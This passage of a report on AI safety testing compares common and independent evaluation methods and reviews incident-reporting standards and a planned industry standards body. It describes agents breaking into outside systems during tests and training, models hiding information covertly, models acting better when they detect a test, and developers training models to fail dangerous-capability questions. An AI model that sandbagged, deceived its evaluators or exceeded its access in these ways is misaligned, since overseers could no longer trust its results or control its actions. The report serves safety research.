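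Two models can also behave alike for different reasons. Suppose developers A and B both find their agents attacking systems outside a test. A's model may have learned in training that it is rewarded for passing tests by any means, while B's may have misunderstood which systems it could attack. Clearer instructions might solve B's problem but do little for A's, which might require changing the rewards used in training. A shared database that recorded both cases as "unauthorised access" would hide this difference.

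### A remedy tested on one developer's models

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a way to reduce covert behaviour, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts important information, for instance by secretly breaking a rule or doing worse on a test than it could. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

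Some of the remaining cases were serious. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The improvement may therefore be smaller in ordinary use than in the tests.

Results from these two models are weaker evidence that the remedy works generally than results from two companies' models would be. OpenAI made both models and trained both to reason before answering, so they may share whatever made the remedy work. The remedy relies on a model considering written principles and then following its own reasoning. It might work less well, or have different effects, on a model that does little private reasoning or has already been trained on different principles.

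To find out whether the remedy works on its own model, another developer would have to apply it and run the same tests before and after. The remedy changes a model's training, so outsiders usually can't try it on closed models, though they could try it on an openly downloadable one. A fair test would also include a copy of the model given the same amount of other training, since extra training alone might change the results.

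The number of runs also matters, especially if the second model rarely behaved covertly before training. Suppose it did so in 1% of runs. Even if the remedy had no effect, 100 runs after training would include no covert actions about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and the developer could easily conclude that the remedy had worked. With 1,000 runs, an ineffective remedy would produce that result less than 0.01% of the time. Both figures assume that the runs are independent.

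### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

When two airlines fly the same type of aircraft, a mechanical fault at one is a direct warning to the other. AI developers are more like aircraft manufacturers that each build their own designs. Two businesses that use the same AI model are more like the two airlines, so when the model fails at one, the other could learn more from the failure than the developer's competitors could.

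Aircraft types also stay in service for decades, so Haunschild and Sullivan could treat an accident from three years earlier as relevant, although they gave it less weight. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. By the time other developers have studied a weakness in a model, its maker may have replaced the model with one that behaves differently. Lessons about procedure should stay useful for longer, because companies can keep the same test environment through several generations of models.

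Aviation also has many more companies than AI development. The study of 310 airlines calculated rates per departure, a common measure of exposure, and took its reports from one national investigator. AI developers have no such common measure, and no independent body investigates all their incidents. Because there are so few developers, removing their names protects them much less than it protects a pilot among many thousands.

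Lastly, unlike a broken aircraft part, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. A developer could therefore copy another company's remedy, see the failure disappear from its tests and still have the failure in ordinary use.

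## One common measure or several independent ones

Airlines seem to learn more from failures with varied causes than from failures with similar causes, so AI developers might also learn more if they tested their models in different ways. But the more their methods differ, the harder their results are to compare. Developers and governments therefore have to decide how much of the testing should be the same across developers.

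### The case for a common method

The argument for common measurement has three premises:

1. Differences in method can hide differences in danger.
2. A common method removes those differences.
3. Faster comparison lets developers learn faster.

Re-tests strongly support the claim that a test's method can hide how dangerous a model is. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, a capable model given a small token budget could look weaker than a less capable one given a large budget.

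Without a common test, many comparisons are impossible. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results from 24 well-known models on five safety benchmarks. Of the 120 model-benchmark pairs, only 17 had a full result for the current version of the model. Thirteen models had no results, even for an earlier version. One benchmark, made from Anthropic's collection of attack prompts, had results only for Anthropic's models. The researchers then ran all five benchmarks on all 24 models. Their suite covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, which outsiders can test with public prompts. It has no category for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where common tests are harder to arrange.

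A common method removes only some of the differences. The gap between the Singapore and US institutes' mathematics scores nearly disappeared once the institutes had compared their code and logs. But the harness that Anthropic used in 2025 to test both its own and OpenAI's models still suited Claude better than o3.

There is much less evidence that faster comparison leads to faster learning. Common scores would help a government decide which model to examine first, but Anthropic found its break-ins without needing one, by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. The national institutes reviewed their logs more quickly once they had agreed on prompts and software, but that is evidence of faster testing, which may or may not lead to faster fixes.

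### The case for independent methods

The argument for several independent measures is that every test misses something, so if all developers use one test, they all miss the same things. They also know what the test rewards and can train their models towards it.

Errors in a common test can persist for a long time, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024, after software developers had checked them, and every major AI developer later used it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of programming ability.

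The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI examined the ones where flaws were most likely. But 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of the set, so a model that solved everything correctly could lose up to 16 points. The flaws may have favoured models with more exposure to the answers in training, because a model that could reproduce the original programmers' solution could pass a test that rejected other correct solutions. If the flaws instead lowered every model's score equally, they did not change the ranking.

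These flaws could also have affected judgements about how dangerous models were. Anthropic and OpenAI both used parts of SWE-bench Verified to assess whether their models could automate AI research. Anthropic used a hard subset, where flawed problems were probably more common. If the two companies had compared results and found that their models failed the same problems, they might have concluded that those problems were beyond current AI.

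Keeping a test private doesn't prevent errors either. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Epoch keeps most of the problems secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also means few outsiders can check them. Errors are especially easy to overlook when everyone expects models to fail, and the best model scored only about 5% on the hardest tier when Epoch launched it in July 2025.

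One advantage of a common test is that a single audit can warn every user about a flaw. If ten developers had private tests with similar flaws, each would have to find its own flaw. Faults at Irregular, a testing company, affected four developers, but one change then covered all of its customers.

The evidence that developers train towards known tests is less direct. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked closer to the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on those CAISI chose, but training on public questions is only one possible reason. On dangerous-capability tests, a developer may also have an incentive to score low, because a low score may spare it from adding safeguards. It could train a model to refuse or fail the known questions without reducing the model's ability to answer similar ones.

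### Why separate tests may fail together

Using several tests helps only if they miss different things. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined a similar assumption about software. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran every version on a million inputs.

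Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. Students who worked separately, even at different universities, made mistakes that showed up on the same inputs.

Having many versions was still useful, because no input caused more than eight of the 27 to fail, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right every time. The experiment is evidence against assuming that separate teams make independent errors, but it doesn't show that a second team adds nothing.

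AI developers' tests may have the same gaps if they start from the same threat model, just as the students started from the same specification. If every company tests only how much its model helps a novice, none will learn how much it helps a state laboratory, even if their test questions differ.

AI graders can also make the same mistakes as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to have more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also made similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

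Some of that agreement may come from questions with a wrong official answer, because two models that both give the right answer would then count as making the same mistake. The study also didn't examine tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, it gives developers reason to doubt that replacing one strong AI grader with one from another company will remove most of the errors.

The value of a second test depends on how strongly its misses are correlated with those of the first. If each test has a chance q of missing a danger, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

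chance that both miss = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

Suppose two tests each miss a danger 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both tests miss it 4% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. With a correlation of 1, it is 20%, the same as with one test, so the second test adds nothing.

Developers' current tests probably overlap more than the number of developers suggests, since several companies rely on SecureBio's virology test and Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

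### When several tests are better than one

Independent tests protect people only if developers share what they find. Suppose three developers' models all have the same hidden danger, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. The developers can all use one test, or each can use its own. The assumptions most favorable to separate tests are that their misses are unrelated and that a developer who hears about the danger can always find it in its own model.

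| Arrangement | Chance that all three miss the danger | Chance that at least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| One common test | 20% | 20% |
| Three independent tests, with findings kept private | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Three independent tests, with findings shared | 0.8% | 0.8% |

If developers keep their findings private, independent tests make it very likely that someone discovers the danger (1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%), but they also make it more likely that some developer unknowingly releases a dangerous model (1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%). The common test is therefore safer if one such release could cause a disaster. Independent tests are far better once developers share their findings.

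Developers could get much of the same benefit by running all three tests on every model. This would cost more and require them to share tests or model access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

### Mixed designs

Developers could keep their own tests and also run a small common set, whose results would link the private tests to one scale. Each developer could run the common set once with fixed settings and once with its own harness, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra. The first result would help readers compare models, and the difference between the two would show how much each developer's harness adds.

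The common set would need enough questions to distinguish real differences between models from chance. If two models each answer about half of 50 shared questions correctly, chance alone could put their scores up to about 20 points apart (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/50)). With 200 questions, the figure is about 10 points. Developers could also link the common set to their private tests more precisely by running older models on both.

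An error in a small common set can also spread to every result that depends on it, a weakness that one developer's private test doesn't have. Suppose a developer trains a model to fail the common questions, so that it appears one unit less able than it is. The model's result on the developer's private test then makes that test look one unit easier than it is. Every other model from the same developer that took the private test appears one unit less able too. Examiners reduce this risk by checking whether each shared question works the same way for different groups, and AI testers could do the same.

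Another option is to standardise reporting and let each developer choose its own tests. The STREAM checklist does this for chemical and biological tests. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a similar step for incidents. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary definitions for organisations that train or test AI agents. Under these definitions, a "control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits, controls or security measures their operator set. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, do not count as uninstructed.

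These definitions cover events that the state laws leave out. In the earlier invented example, an agent used a forgotten connection to log in to another company's server. California and New York would not count this, but it would probably be a control incident, since the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. The break-ins during Irregular's tests are harder to classify. The operator told the models to attack a target but didn't mean the real company with the same name, so one developer could call that attack uninstructed and another could disagree.

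Common reporting lets developers use different tests, so they needn't all share one test's blind spots. It also lets readers see why results differ. But it can't put results from unrelated tests on one scale, and a developer with poor monitoring will still report too few incidents, however clearly "incident" is defined.

A third design uses private tests that change over time. An outside body could give every developer the same secret set of 40 questions and replace the oldest ten each round. The 30 remaining questions would allow results to be compared from one round to the next, and no question would be used for more than four rounds. Developers would have less chance to train towards the test. The body could publish retired questions so that outsiders could look for errors like those in FrontierMath, though it couldn't safely publish hazardous biology questions.

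Even if the questions are rotated, everyone still depends on the judgement of one body. If its staff never think of a certain kind of attack, the new questions won't test for it either. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because a tester who uses a developer's online service sends them to that developer's computers. The developer would have to agree not to store them.

### The planned Standards Authority

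Accounts conflict over whether the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a proposed standards body for advanced AI, has started work. The best-sourced accounts, from September 2026, describe it as a plan. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the matter who said the companies hoped to launch the body, whose name was tentative, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

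The Authority is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had called for a US-led body of this kind to examine advanced models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the Authority would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

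Common incident reports would add little risk of a shared blind spot, because each developer would keep its own tests. Common tests before release would make scores easier to compare, but every member could miss the same danger. Certification could make outside auditors more competent, but if the Authority approved only those who used its preferred methods, they would lose some of the independence that makes them useful.

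The comparison with FINRA is also incomplete, because FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most US brokerage firms have to join it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, according to The Information's report as described by Stan. That plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the companies then decided to proceed without federal oversight.

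In July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that early design choices would decide whether such a body could work. Oversight is one of the most important choices, because without it the Authority's founders would write the tests used to judge their own models. They might also, even unintentionally, choose a harness that favors their models over other developers' models.

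Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, calls for enforceable federal rules and lists as a minimum condition that developers must not set safety standards alone. ARI accepts that much of the technical expertise is inside the companies.

That expertise is the best argument for letting developers take part. Supporters can also say that a voluntary body could start work while governments are still arguing, and that the nuclear industry's own institute visits plants to check whether they have acted on earlier lessons. But that institute works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down, so it is better evidence for industry standards with government oversight than without it.

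### Best practice before formal standards

The UK's AISI proposes a slower route in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. It will work with developers and others on practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, partly because some risks now arise while developers are still building a model.

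OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the breach of the Medicare portal apparently happened during training. A standard that required tests only before public release would have applied too late to prevent either breach.

The main objection to formal standards is that they can become entrenched. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing standards for AI risk were written before general-purpose AI and change less often than developers' own safety policies. *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports a similar concern from AISI's director, who said people should not expect mature standards for current uses of AI while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

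People can also keep using a common test after its flaws are known. CAISI included SWE-bench Verified in its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, three months after OpenAI's audit. There can be good reasons to keep a familiar test, since many older models already have scores on it and results from a new test wouldn't be comparable. But the longer a test is used, the stronger these reasons become and the harder it is to replace a flawed one.

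One approach is to standardise only what is settled. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They argue that traditional standards organisations should concentrate on well-established issues and work with more specialised partners on newer technical ones. In testing, definitions and log formats are probably more settled than the choice of cyber tasks or the score that should count as dangerous.

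A standard can also specify a procedure instead of a number. For example, Seah and colleagues advise testers to raise the token limit until extra tokens stop helping. A rule like this would stay useful for longer than any fixed limit. Testers might stop at different limits, but they could still compare models at the largest limit they all reached.

Governments could also avoid relying on one standards body by licensing several and letting them compete. That would preserve some variety in methods, but developers might choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, the government would need to run some common tests on models from each body's members, so even this system would need a small common measure.
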